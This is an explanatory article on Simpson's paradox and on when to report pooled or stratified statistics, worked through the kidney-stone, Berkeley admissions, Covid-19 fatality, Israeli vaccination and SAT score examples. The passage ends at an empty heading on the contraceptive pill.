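# Simpson's paradox and the choice between pooled and separate figures in reported statistics

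## How pooled and separate figures can point opposite ways

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison comes out one way in the total and the opposite way in every group that makes up the total. For example, one treatment can have the higher success rate across all patients but the lower success rate among both mild and severe cases. This can happen even when every count is correct. Researchers have found the pattern in hospital records, Covid-19 death rates, airline punctuality figures and, most famously, graduate admissions at Berkeley. Some statisticians call it the Yule–Simpson paradox, as does the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

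A pooled figure is a rate or average over all cases. Stratified figures are the same rate or average calculated separately for each group, or stratum. The aggregation level is how finely someone divides the cases before calculating the figures. A reversal occurs when the pooled figure favours one side and the figure in every stratum favours the other.

### The kidney-stone figures

The standard medical example is a comparison of ways to remove kidney stones. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) reported on 1,052 patients, including 350 who had open surgery and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small incision. A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery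 succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and the keyhole operation in 289 (83%).

In 1994 Steven Julious and Mark Mullee used the same patients to illustrate Simpson's paradox in the *British Medical Journal*, this time splitting the stones by size. The split was available in the original paper's tables, which are the source of all the counts in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019).

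| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery's success rate is about six points higher for small stones (under 2 cm across) and four points higher for large ones, but almost five points lower overall. The "large" row also includes patients with several stones, according to Bonovas and Piovani (2023) in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, so it pools different kinds of case and could have been divided further.

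The example illustrates the arithmetic of a reversal well, but it is weak evidence about which operation is better. Only 80 keyhole patients had large stones, and four more successes among them would have put the keyhole operation ahead in that row and removed the reversal. None of the three gaps in the table is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, so each could be due to chance. Data from more patients might have confirmed the pattern or removed it. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, prove that a growing dataset can move in and out of reversal indefinitely, with the favoured side changing along the way.

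### A pooled rate is a weighted average

The two groups of patients had very different stones. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large ones, which are harder to clear by either method, while more than three quarters of the keyhole patients had small ones. The shares of each stratum among the cases on one side of a comparison are that side's mix, and the mix is what connects the rows of the table to its bottom line:

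pooled rate = (share with small stones × success rate on small stones) + (share with large stones × success rate on large stones)

For open surgery this gives 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%. For the keyhole operation it gives 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%. Each total is an average of the small-stone and large-stone rates, but the weights differ between the two operations. Open surgery's total is close to its large-stone rate and the keyhole total is close to its small-stone rate, so comparing the totals mostly means comparing open surgery on hard cases with keyhole surgery on easy ones.

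It is possible to work out how lopsided the mixes had to be. Keep all four stratum rates as they are, keep the open-surgery group as it is, and let *x* be the share of keyhole patients with small stones. The keyhole total is then 0.8667*x* + 0.6875(1 − *x*), and it equals open surgery's 0.78 when

*x* = (0.78 − 0.6875) / (0.8667 − 0.6875) ≈ 0.516.

Keyhole surgery therefore has the higher overall success rate once more than about 52% of its patients have small stones. The actual share was 77%. Had it been 25%, matching the open-surgery group, the overall keyhole rate would have been 73%; at 60% it would have been 79.5%. Only the mix of patients changes between these scenarios, not the surgeons' performance. Open surgery would have matched keyhole surgery's actual overall rate if 48% of its own patients had had small stones.

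The same sums split the keyhole operation's 4.6-point lead in the table into two parts. With open surgery's mix of patients, the keyhole operation would have been 4.8 points behind. Its easier mix of patients added 9.4 points. A reversal happens when the second part is bigger than the first and has the opposite sign.

Most people do not expect this reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a survey in which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students whether a higher ratio in both of two groups guarantees a higher ratio when the groups are merged. Only 12% correctly answered that it does not. The numbers of successes and patients can be added across groups but success rates can't, and it is natural to overlook the difference.

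Accounts of why the mixes differed do not fit together well. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery except for very large stones, which would make stone size the reason for the choice of operation. But Julious and Mullee described the study as a historical comparison, with the open operations dating from 1972 to 1980 and the keyhole ones from 1980 to 1985. If so, most of these patients' surgeons were not choosing between the two operations. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the interpretation may differ. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as scanning or aftercare, would also differ between the two groups, and splitting by stone size does not correct for that.

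### When a reversal can happen

Call the two sides A and B, and suppose there are two strata. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be A's success rates in them, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ be B's. Let *w* be the share of A's cases that fall in stratum 1, and *v* the share of B's. The pooled rates are

A = *w a*₁ + (1 − *w*) *a*₂ and B = *v b*₁ + (1 − *v*) *b*₂.

In a reversal, *a*₁ > *b*₁ and *a*₂ > *b*₂, but A < B. This can happen only if several conditions hold.

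The mixes must differ, so *w* ≠ *v*. If they are equal, subtracting one total from the other gives

A − B = *w*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *w*)(*a*₂ − *b*₂),

which is a sum of positive terms. In words, the dividing variable must be related to which side a case falls on.

The dividing variable must also be related to the outcome on both sides, so *a*₁ ≠ *a*₂ and *b*₁ ≠ *b*₂. Suppose A had the same success rate in both strata. Its total would be that rate whatever its mix, and because that rate is higher than B's in each stratum, it would also be higher than any average of B's rates. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that both inequalities are necessary. The stratum with the better outcomes must also be more common on the side with the higher total rate, as small stones were among the keyhole patients.

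Finally, a reversal requires the two sides' ranges of stratum rates to overlap. A pooled rate always lies within the range of the stratum rates it averages, so if A's worst stratum rate is better than B's best, no mix can put B ahead. For the kidney stones, the ranges overlap a good deal. Open surgery's pooled rate could have been anything from 73.0% to 93.1%, and the keyhole rate anything from 68.8% to 86.7%. The most extreme allocation, with every open operation on a large stone and every keyhole operation on a small one, would have given the keyhole side a lead of nearly 14 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whenever the ranges overlap in this way, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal from the same stratum rates.

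A related test comes from a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. A third variable can explain away a gap between two groups only if it makes at least as large a difference to the outcome as the gap itself. In the kidney data, small stones did better than large ones by 16 points (88% against 72%), and the gap between the treatments was only 5 points, so stone size meets this condition. Nickerson and Brown treat this as showing that the reversal will occur, but the condition does not guarantee one. If both treatments had the same mix of small and large stones, the 16-point difference would remain and no reversal could occur. The test is most useful for ruling variables out, because a variable that shifts the success rate by two points cannot account for a five-point gap.

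The requirement that the strata differ in outcome can be met simply by the way the strata are defined. Bonovas and Piovani describe figures from eight Dutch hospitals on urinary tract infections in patients who did and did not receive preventive antibiotics. Overall, 3.3% of the patients on antibiotics and 4.6% of the others became infected, so the drugs look protective. In the hospitals with low infection rates the figures were 1.8% with antibiotics and 0.7% without, and in the hospitals with high rates they were 13.3% and 6.5%, so the drugs look harmful in both groups. The pooled figures reverse this because 61% of patients in the low-rate hospitals got antibiotics, against 10% in the high-rate ones. But the hospitals were divided at an infection rate of 2.5%, so the two groups were certain to differ in outcome, whatever the effect of antibiotics. The 0.7% rate also rests on just five infections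 among 720 patients. The reversal is arithmetically real but hard to interpret.

Equal mixes are what a large randomised trial provides. If a coin toss decides who gets which operation, each operation ends up with about the same share of small stones. The same goes for the share of old patients, or heavy ones, or patients with some condition that no one has diagnosed. The weights in the two averages are then nearly identical, and a side that wins in every stratum wins in total. This protection has limits:

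- In a small trial the coin can easily send more of the hard cases one way. Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention*, make this point about trials in general.
- Randomising only balances what was already settled when the coin fell. If an analyst divides the patients by something that happened after treatment began, such as whether they finished the course, the mixes can differ as much as in any other data.
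- Adding several trials together can bring the problem back. If one trial gave the new drug to half of its patients and another gave it to three quarters, the trial a patient belonged to becomes a dividing variable with unequal mixes.

### Patterns that resemble a reversal

The name Simpson's paradox covers several related effects. The kidney stone data show a full reversal. In another variety, the two sides do equally well in every stratum and differ only in the total. If both operations had cleared 90% of small stones and 70% of large ones, the actual mixes of patients would have given open surgery a success rate of 75% overall and the keyhole operation 85%. That gap would have come entirely from the keyhole operation's larger share of small stones. A difference present in every stratum can also vanish in the total.

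In a milder variety, the total favours the same side as the strata, but by a margin larger or smaller than in any of them. If the two groups of kidney patients had swapped mixes, open surgery would have come out ahead by 88.5% to 73.2%, a lead of 15 points, although its leads within the strata were only six and four points. Statisticians call this the amalgamation paradox, and full reversals are a special case of it. The milder variety is probably the one to worry about in ordinary reports, because a figure with the right sign but three times the right size does not look odd.

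Researchers define Simpson's paradox differently. With two strata and a total, each comparison can come out higher, equal or lower, which makes 27 possible patterns. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay show that all 27 can occur, but they apply the name to only four: the two full reversals and the two cases in which both strata favor the same group but the total shows no difference. Yashaswini Mittal's 1991 definition, read literally, covers 15 of the 27, including the pattern with no difference in either stratum or the total. Measuring how common the paradox is therefore requires choosing a definition first.

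Whether pooling changes a result can also depend on the measure. Medical papers often report odds ratios instead of differences in rates. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Suppose two strata each make up half of the treated group and half of the untreated group. In the first, 90% of treated cases and 50% of untreated cases succeed, so the odds are 9 and 1 and the odds ratio is 9. In the second, the rates are 50% and 10%, the odds are 1 and 1/9, and the odds ratio is again 9. When the strata are pooled, the rates become 70% and 30% and the odds ratio falls to about 5.4, although the difference in rates is 40 points both in each stratum and in the total.

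When the mixes are equal, pooling cannot reverse the direction of an odds ratio, but it can shrink the ratio considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example by Sander Greenland in which the ratio halves. A change in an odds ratio when an analyst adds a variable therefore doesn't show that the mixes were unequal.

### Early history

Karl Pearson, in an 1899 paper on the inheritance of fertility, and George Udny Yule, in 1903, described associations that appear in mixed data and disappear once the analyst separates the groups. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel included a full reversal as an exercise in a 1934 logic textbook, using deaths from tuberculosis in New York and Richmond, Virginia, in 1910. Loukas and Chung reproduce the counts. Per 100,000 residents, 224 died in Richmond and 186 in New York, yet Richmond had the lower rate among both black residents (332 against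 559) and white residents (162 against 179). Black residents, who died at much higher rates in both cities, made up 37% of Richmond and 2% of New York. Colin Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972, referring to a short 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. In that paper's main example, an invented table of 52 cases, the effect disappears in the total rather than reversing. A treatment helps men a little (62% survive with it, 57% without) and women a little (44% against 40%), but makes no difference overall (50% each way). The table has 52 cases because Simpson also applied the same counts to a pack of playing cards that a baby had been handling, with plain or court card in place of treated or untreated, colour in place of survival, and dirt in place of sex. The separate tables give the sensible answer for the patients, but the total gives it for the cards, because dirt has no bearing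 on how many court cards in a pack are red.

### Three kinds of dividing variable

Simpson's two stories have identical counts, so a rule based only on the counts cannot distinguish between them. The stories differ in how the dividing variable came to be connected with the other two variables, which can happen in three basic ways.

A confounder influences both which group a case falls into and the outcome. People who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake with a headache, because heavy drinking tends to cause both. Among people who drank the same amount, the link goes away.

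A mediator is a variable through which the thing being compared affects the outcome. For example, setting an earlier alarm gets a commuter to work on time by letting them catch an earlier train. If someone compares only commuters who caught the same train, the alarm will seem to make no difference, even though it was the reason they caught that train.

A collider is a variable that two others influence, and sorting cases by it makes those two correlated. For example, a restaurant can survive on good food or a good location. Even if food quality and location are unrelated across all the restaurants that ever opened, surviving restaurants in bad locations will tend to have better food than those in good locations, because restaurants with both bad food and a bad location have closed.

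Older definitions did not always separate confounders from mediators. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Charig, 1995), a letter replying to Julious and Mullee, quotes their account of confounding, which requires that "the exposure and outcome are strongly associated with a third variable". The earlier train meets that requirement as well as the drinking does. Association runs in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator, which differ only in the direction of causation. More data of the same kind would not reveal that direction either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a mediator could have generated any figures that a confounder could.

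Stone size looks like a confounder, since an operation cannot change how big the stone was beforehand. Many other dividing variables are harder to classify, and the rules for deciding which ones to adjust for depend on causal assumptions. A report has to present something before those questions are settled, and it often has room for only one number. In the kidney-stone example, the pooled and separate figures are both arithmetically correct but favor different operations, so the writer has to choose which to report.

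## The case for reporting the groups separately

The usual advice on finding a reversal is to trust the separate figures. People compare two operations, two hospitals or two sets of applicants to learn how the operation, the hospital or the applicant's group affects the result. A pooled gap can measure that effect only if both sides had the same mix of cases. Otherwise it also reflects differences between the cases, as it did for the kidney stones.

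Patients also often know which group they are in, and someone with a large stone learns little from a success rate for keyhole surgery that is based mostly on small ones. If the separate figures come with the counts, readers can calculate the pooled figure from them, but they can't recover the separate figures from the pooled one.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

Most people who know this argument learned it from the example of the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, its graduate division received complete applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women, and admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Eugene Hammel, an anthropologist and associate dean, saw the gap and looked for the departments responsible, since departments make most of the admission decisions, but he couldn't find them. Peter Bickel, a Berkeley statistician, told Ritov (2011), in *A Random Walk with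 Drift*, that Hammel brought him the problem and that he replied with an invented example showing that the overall gap didn't contradict what Hammel found in the departments.

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell retrace their search for bias step by step, including their mistakes, because they expected other investigators to make the same ones. If men and women had had equal chances across the campus, about 1,771 women would have been admitted. Only 1,494 were, a shortfall of 277, which is far too large to put down to chance. They then looked for the shortfall in individual departments, where it should have appeared, setting aside 16 of the 101 that had either no women applicants or no rejections. Four of the other 85 had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than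 expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The explanation was that men and women had tended to apply to different departments. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard to get into. The authors compare this to a school of equally sized fish swimming toward a net with two sizes of mesh. The females all try the small mesh and the males all try the large one, so every fish that gets through is male, even though the net stops fish only by size.

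For a fairer comparison, they multiplied each department's admission rate for all applicants by the number of women who had applied there, then added up the results. This gave 1,433 expected admissions. The departments had admitted 1,493 women (leaving out a few departments with a single applicant), 60 more than expected. A difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The same calculation gave a surplus of 24 women in 1969, a shortfall of four in 1970, and surpluses of 25 in 1971 and seven in 1972, all well within the range of chance.

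The authors concluded that the admissions committees "seem quite fair on the whole", but not that women had been treated fairly. In their view women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Mathematics was a large part of the reason, because girls had less preparation in it and the departments that required more of it tended to admit a larger share of their applicants. The humanities and social sciences required less, but their students took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new students.

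Later writers have drawn different conclusions from the case. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), on European non-discrimination law and AI, uses it to argue for comparing people within groups such as departments before inferring bias. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) accepts that the departments admitted men and women at similar rates, but points out that people can still judge the outcome unfair because of what shaped women's choice of department.

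Berkeley was never sued over these figures, although many textbooks and papers say it was, among them *The quantification of Simpsons paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2021). The refsmmat report *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) looked for the court case and found none. It quotes Bickel telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the associate dean "thought that the university might be sued". In Ritov's interview, the worry is that the government would cut Berkeley's funding. Similarly, according to a note in the 1975 article, federal agencies relying on the pooled figures would have felt justified in withholding research money.

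### The six largest departments

Textbooks usually print figures for only the six largest departments, identified by letters instead of names. These departments had 4,526 applicants, a little over a third of the total.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 89 of 108 (82.4%) | +20.3 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63.0%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | +5.0 |
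| C | 120 of 325 (36.9%) | 202 of 593 (34.1%) | −2.9 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33.1%) | 131 of 375 (34.9%) | +1.8 |
| E | 53 of 191 (27.7%) | 94 of 393 (23.9%) | −3.8 |
| F | 22 of 373 (5.9%) | 24 of 341 (7.0%) | +1.1 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | −14.2 |

Men did better in departments C and E, so this is not a full reversal, even though it is the standard example of one. The pooled gap for these departments is 14 points, wider than the 10-point gap across the campus. The table does show that a large gap in the total can exist without a matching gap in the departments. More than half of the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women applied to those two departments.

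Anyone who wants a single number from this table needs a way to combine the departments without bringing the unequal mixes back in. The standard method is direct standardisation, which recalculates each side's overall rate as if both sides had the same mix. On the Berkeley figures it works as follows:

1. Choose a standard mix. Here it is all the applicants to the six departments, men and women together: 933 to A, 585 to B, 918 to C, 792 to D, 584 to E and 714 to F.
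2. Apply the men's admission rate in each department to those numbers. Department A would admit 62.1% of 933, or 579 people, department B would admit 369, and the six together would admit 1,753.
3. Apply the women's rates to the same numbers. Department A would now admit 769 people, and the six together would admit 1,946.
4. Divide both totals by 4,526. The standardised rates are 38.7% for men and 43.0% for women.

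Women now lead by 4.3 points, whereas they trailed by 14.2 points in the pooled figures. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, an extract from a statistics textbook, does the same calculation with rounded rates and gets 39% for men and 43% for women.

It is easier to see what the method does if the four steps are written as one. Let *s* be a department's share of the standard mix, *f* the women's admission rate there and *m* the men's. Then

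standardised gap = sum over the departments of *s* × (*f* − *m*).

The result is a weighted average of the last column of the table, and the analyst picks the weights. Soetewey (2026), in *Why the overall rate can flip*, tries several:

| Standard mix | Men | Women | Women's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 38.7% | 43.0% | +4.3 |
| Men's applications | 44.5% | 51.6% | +7.1 |
| Women's applications | 30.2% | 30.4% | +0.1 |
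| Each department equal | 38.1% | 41.7% | +3.6 |

If the departments had admitted men at the women's rates, 1,389 of the men who applied would have got in instead of 1,198. If they had admitted women at the men's rates, 555 of the women would have got in instead of 557. So women had a seven-point advantage when the rates are compared using the men's mix of applications, but the women who actually applied gained almost nothing from it, because they had mostly applied to departments where women had no advantage.

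Nearly all the disagreement comes from department A, where women led by 20 points. Of all applicants, 31% of the men and 6% of the women applied there, so its weight depends heavily on whose applications set the standard. As Soetewey points out, it contributes 4.2 of the 4.3 points on the combined mix, and without it the standardised rates are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women. A reader who saw only "43% against 39%" could not tell that the lead came from one department with 108 women applicants.

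The women's mix of departments seems the natural standard for judging a charge that Berkeley mistreated the women who applied, and it is close to what Bickel and colleagues used. Their method, applied to these six departments, gives 542 expected admissions of women, against 557 actual ones. Department A admitted 19 more women than expected, and the other five together admitted about four fewer.

An analyst could also choose a mix that puts men ahead. With half of the applicants in C and half in E, men would lead by just over three points. This can happen only because men lead in some departments and women in others. In a full reversal like the kidney-stone one, the same side leads under every standard mix. When different sides lead in different strata, a standardised figure is hard to interpret without its standard mix, and printing the rows next to it is safer.

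### Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, age played much the same part as department had at Berkeley. By 9 March 2020 Italy had recorded 357 deaths among 8,026 confirmed cases, a fatality rate of 4.4%. China's figures up to mid-February showed 1,023 deaths among 44,672 cases, or 2.3%. The age breakdown comes from von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*:

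| Age | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China | Share of Italy's cases | Share of China's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10–19 | 0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 20–29 | 0% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 30–39 | 0% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 17.0% |
| 40–49 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 19.2% |
| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 8.8% |
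| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19.1% | 3.2% |

Italy had a lower fatality rate than China in every age band except the youngest, where neither country had recorded a death. But 41% of Italy's patients were 70 or older, against 12% of China's. Italians are older on average, and the paper suggests that differences in testing and in contact between generations may also have contributed to this age gap.

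Italy's age-standardised fatality rate is lower than China's whichever country's mix of ages is the standard. With China's mix, Italy's rate would have been 1.5%, about 0.8 points below China's. With Italy's mix, China's would have been 5.6%, about 1.1 points above Italy's.

The favourable comparison lasted only days. By 12 March, Italy's fatality rate was 9.6% for patients in their seventies and 17.0% for those over 80, both above the Chinese rates. Around the middle of the month, Italy's rate standardised to China's ages rose above China's, at about the time of reports that hospitals in the north were close to collapse. Italy's total was above China's throughout, so someone watching only the totals would have seen a high rate getting higher. The age-specific rates show that the gap was no longer due only to Italy's patients being older.

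Sorting patients by age does not make them alike in other ways, though. These rates count only confirmed cases, so a country that tests mainly people in hospital will appear to have a deadlier disease than one that also tests people with no symptoms. Most people on the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship, were tested. About half of the 619 detected cases had no symptoms, and the fatality rate was 1.1%, although the passengers were mostly old. Deaths also come weeks after infections. Many of Italy's patients on 9 March had only recently fallen ill, so its early rates were probably too low, and some of the later rise may reflect deaths among patients who had already been counted as cases.

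The wider dataset suggests that age mix is a common problem for totals of this kind. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared 11 countries and the cruise ship in pairs, counting each pair in both directions. In 64 of the 132 comparisons, the difference in age mix and the difference in age-specific fatality pushed the total in opposite directions. These are not necessarily all reversals, because the age-specific effect can still be larger.

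### Israel's vaccinated patients

Israel had vaccinated most of its population early, and in August 2021 it was in the middle of a Delta wave. A Reuters report published in The Algemeiner, *Israeli Doctors Find Severe COVID-19 Breakthrough Cases Mostly in Older, Sicker Patients*, said that around half of the country's 600 patients in hospital with severe illness had received two doses. On 15 August, 301 of the 515 serious cases on the Health Ministry's dashboard, or 58%, were fully vaccinated. Some commentators took figures like these as evidence that the vaccine had stopped working.

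The 58% is a share of patients, and it depends on how many people in the country were vaccinated. If everyone had been, it would have been 100% however well the vaccine worked. Since nearly 80% of Israelis aged 12 and over had had both doses, a useless vaccine would have produced a figure near 80%, or higher given that the vaccinated were older. Dividing the patients by the number of people in each group gives a rate, and splitting the rates by age changes the result again:

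| Serious cases per 100,000 people | Unvaccinated | Fully vaccinated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 to 49 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 92% |
| Aged 50 and over | 91.9 | 13.6 | 85% |
| All aged 12 and over | 16.4 | 5.3 | 68% |

The overall reduction is smaller than the reduction in either age group, so this is a case of the amalgamation paradox and not a reversal. About 86% of the unvaccinated were under 50, when serious illness was rare, while well over a third of the vaccinated were 50 or older. If the unvaccinated had had the same age mix as the vaccinated, their rate would have been about 37 per 100,000, and the overall reduction would have been about 86%.

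Other figures from the same month support the same conclusion. Michigan Public (2021) reported Health Ministry data showing 178.7 serious cases per 100,000 among unvaccinated people over 60, nine times the rate among vaccinated people of that age. But the two groups differed in more than age. Many unvaccinated people had already had Covid-19 and were partly immune, which would make the vaccine look less effective than it was.

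Two age groups were also sometimes too few. In *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters*, Morris (2021) analysed deaths and critical cases from 10 August to 8 September using figures split at age 60. Morris also had to exclude children from the younger group, because they were mostly unvaccinated and hardly ever died of Covid-19, which made the unvaccinated under-60s look safer than the adults among them were. Without these adjustments, Morris found, the vaccines appeared to give no protection against death. Although the under-60 rate is more specific than the national total, it still pools everyone from infants to people of 59, so it can mislead in the same way.

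### Kruskal's objection

Splitting a total into groups can change the answer, and splitting those groups further might change it back. The statistician William Kruskal made a version of this point to Bickel in an exchange published in a 1977 book edited by William Fairley and Frederick Mosteller. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), Kruskal argued that comparing men and women within departments gives the wrong answer if some other factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in.

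Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply to an engineering department. Half of the men are well prepared, compared with 80 of the women, because women with weaker preparation have been put off the subject. The department admits 80% of the well-prepared men and 20% of the other men, for a total of 200 men. It admits 60% of the well-prepared women and 10% of the other women, for a total of 50 women. Both sexes have an admission rate of 50%, although women were admitted at a lower rate than men at each level of preparation.

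Bickel and colleagues had assumed that this was not happening. Their calculations require men and women applying to the same field to be equally qualified. They say this could be checked with exam scores and undergraduate grades, but with "enormous practical difficulties". They also concede that the assumption is false for some fields, because women had not had the same preparation in mathematics. A finer breakdown might have mattered in one department they describe, which had admitted fewer women than expected. They thought the likely cause was a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom turned out to be men.

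An average across departments can hide bias too. The 1975 article gives an example with two imaginary departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". If one admits 50 women too few and the other 50 too many, the campus total shows no bias. Checking each department separately can reveal such bias, and the authors did this, but among 85 departments some will look biased by chance. In the department with the strongest bias against women, the result would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000. The probability that at least one of 85 fair departments would look that bad is about 6%.

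Hidden differences between applicants often distort the pooled comparison too, and then they give no reason to go back to it. This reply to Kruskal does not cover his case, however. Men and women might be equally well prepared across the whole campus and differ only within departments, because sex and preparation both affect which department an applicant chooses. Department is then a collider, and dividing by it creates an imbalance that the pooled figures did not have.

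A better reply is that departments made the admissions decisions. An accusation of discrimination is against whoever decides, so dividing the data by department is less arbitrary than dividing it by, say, applicants' home states. It is reasonable to ask anyone who wants to divide the data further to name the factor and show that it is big enough. Suppose good preparation raises an applicant's chance of admission by 50 percentage points for both sexes. To hide a 10-point penalty against women, the well-prepared share of the women applying to a department would have to be 20 points higher than that of the men. To explain the results for the whole campus, such an imbalance would have to offset the penalty in department after department, closely enough to keep the number of women admitted within about 25 of its expected value in each year from 1969 to 1972. That seems unlikely, although a steady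 penalty and a steady advantage in preparation could do it.

The counts alone can't rule out hidden factors. Bhadane and colleagues propose a test that allows for such factors, however strong, using an inequality that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, calculate the same share for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for applicants the department rejected, then add the two numbers. If the sum is above 1 for any department, sex must have affected the decisions directly, whatever the hidden factors.

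The data for the six largest Berkeley departments satisfy the inequality easily, but they would have done so whatever the committees had decided. The highest sum is 0.32, for department C. That department received applications from 12% of the men and 32% of the women, so its sum could not have exceeded 0.44, and the limits for the other five are lower. The figures would have satisfied the inequality even if the six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman. Nobody would believe an innocent explanation of such figures, but they would be relying on what they know about universities and applicants, which is not in the table.

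A practical answer to Kruskal is to measure the factor that might be hidden. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, did this for four graduate programmes at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill over two years, adjusting admission rates for applicants' qualifications. Of the eight comparisons, three showed a slight advantage for women, one a slight advantage for men, and four no sign that sex had mattered. Each advantage went to the sex with fewer applicants. This fits the impression Bickel and colleagues had at Berkeley, where committees that favoured women mostly seemed to be making up for long-standing shortages of women. Maxwell and Jones warn against generalising beyond their programmes, so their result makes hidden discrimination at Berkeley less plausible but does not rule it out.

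Measuring more factors also means dividing the data into smaller groups, which soon become too small to give reliable rates. Department B had only 25 women applicants. Splitting them by two levels of preparation and two levels of exam score would leave about six women in each group, so one more rejection would lower a group's admission rate by about 16 percentage points.

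## The case for reporting the total

Dividing the data can remove part of the effect that people want to measure if the thing being compared moves people from one group to another. Separate figures for each group leave out the effect of that move. They can also create a false difference, because the people who moved have changed the make-up of both groups. The total avoids both problems because it counts every outcome once, whichever group the person ended up in, and doesn't depend on where someone drew the boundaries. It is also closer to what people experience, since a patient who avoids a blood clot benefits whichever category an analyst puts them in.

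### SAT scores and school grades

The SAT is a test that many American students take when they apply to college. It had a verbal and a maths part, each scored from 200 to 800. From 1992 to 2002 the average verbal score rose from 500 to 504, according to the College Board's *A Profile of SAT Program Test Takers* (2003). Over the same period it fell among students with every level of school grades:

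| School grades | Verbal score, 1992 | Verbal score, 2002 | Change in score | Share of students, 1992 | Share of students, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 619 | 607 | −12 | 5% | 7% |
| A | 575 | 565 | −10 | 12% | 17% |
| A− | 546 | 538 | −8 | 14% | 17% |
| B | 486 | 479 | −7 | 52% | 47% |
| C | 434 | 424 | −10 | 17% | 11% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example and gives the overall rise as 501 to 516, but those are the maths averages, as The New York Times' *Better at sums than at summarizing* (2002) confirms. The verbal scores did show the reversal, but the total rose by only four points.

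The usual explanation is grade inflation. Suppose four students score 600, 550, 500 and 450, and only the top one gets an A while the others get Bs. The A average is 600 and the B average is 500. If the school grades more generously and gives the second student an A too, the averages drop to 575 and 475, although nobody's score has changed. Both drop because the student who moved had the highest score among the Bs and now has the lowest among the As. The example comes from *Monotone regrouping, regression, and Simpson's Paradox* (Rinott and Tam, 2003), which proves that such a reversal is "natural rather than surprising" under certain conditions, including that average scores rise with grades.

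Standardisation makes the comparison more misleading here, because it treats the 2002 students in the A bands as typical of 1992's A students, when some of them would have got a B in 1992. Reweighting the 2002 band averages to the 1992 mix of grades gives an overall average about eight points lower than in 1992.

The grade bands also hide most of the improvement in maths. The Digest of Education Statistics' *Scholastic Assessment Test score averages, by selected student characteristics* (2002) shows the maths average rising by eight points between 1996 and 2002, while no band rose by more than one point and most fell.

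Grading may have become more lenient, or students may have got better at schoolwork in ways that the verbal test didn't measure. Either change would have moved students up a band. The A students of 2002 were therefore a different sort of group from those of 1992, so a fall in their average is poor evidence that students were getting worse, though it is better evidence about grades. An admissions officer who wanted to know whether an A+ still meant what it used to would need the figures for A+ students, not the total.

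The SAT total has its own weakness because it covers only the students who took the test. The College Board warns against using average scores to compare schools or states, because students choose whether to take the test. A change in who takes it can move the average without any change in what students know.

### The contraceptive pill and blood clots

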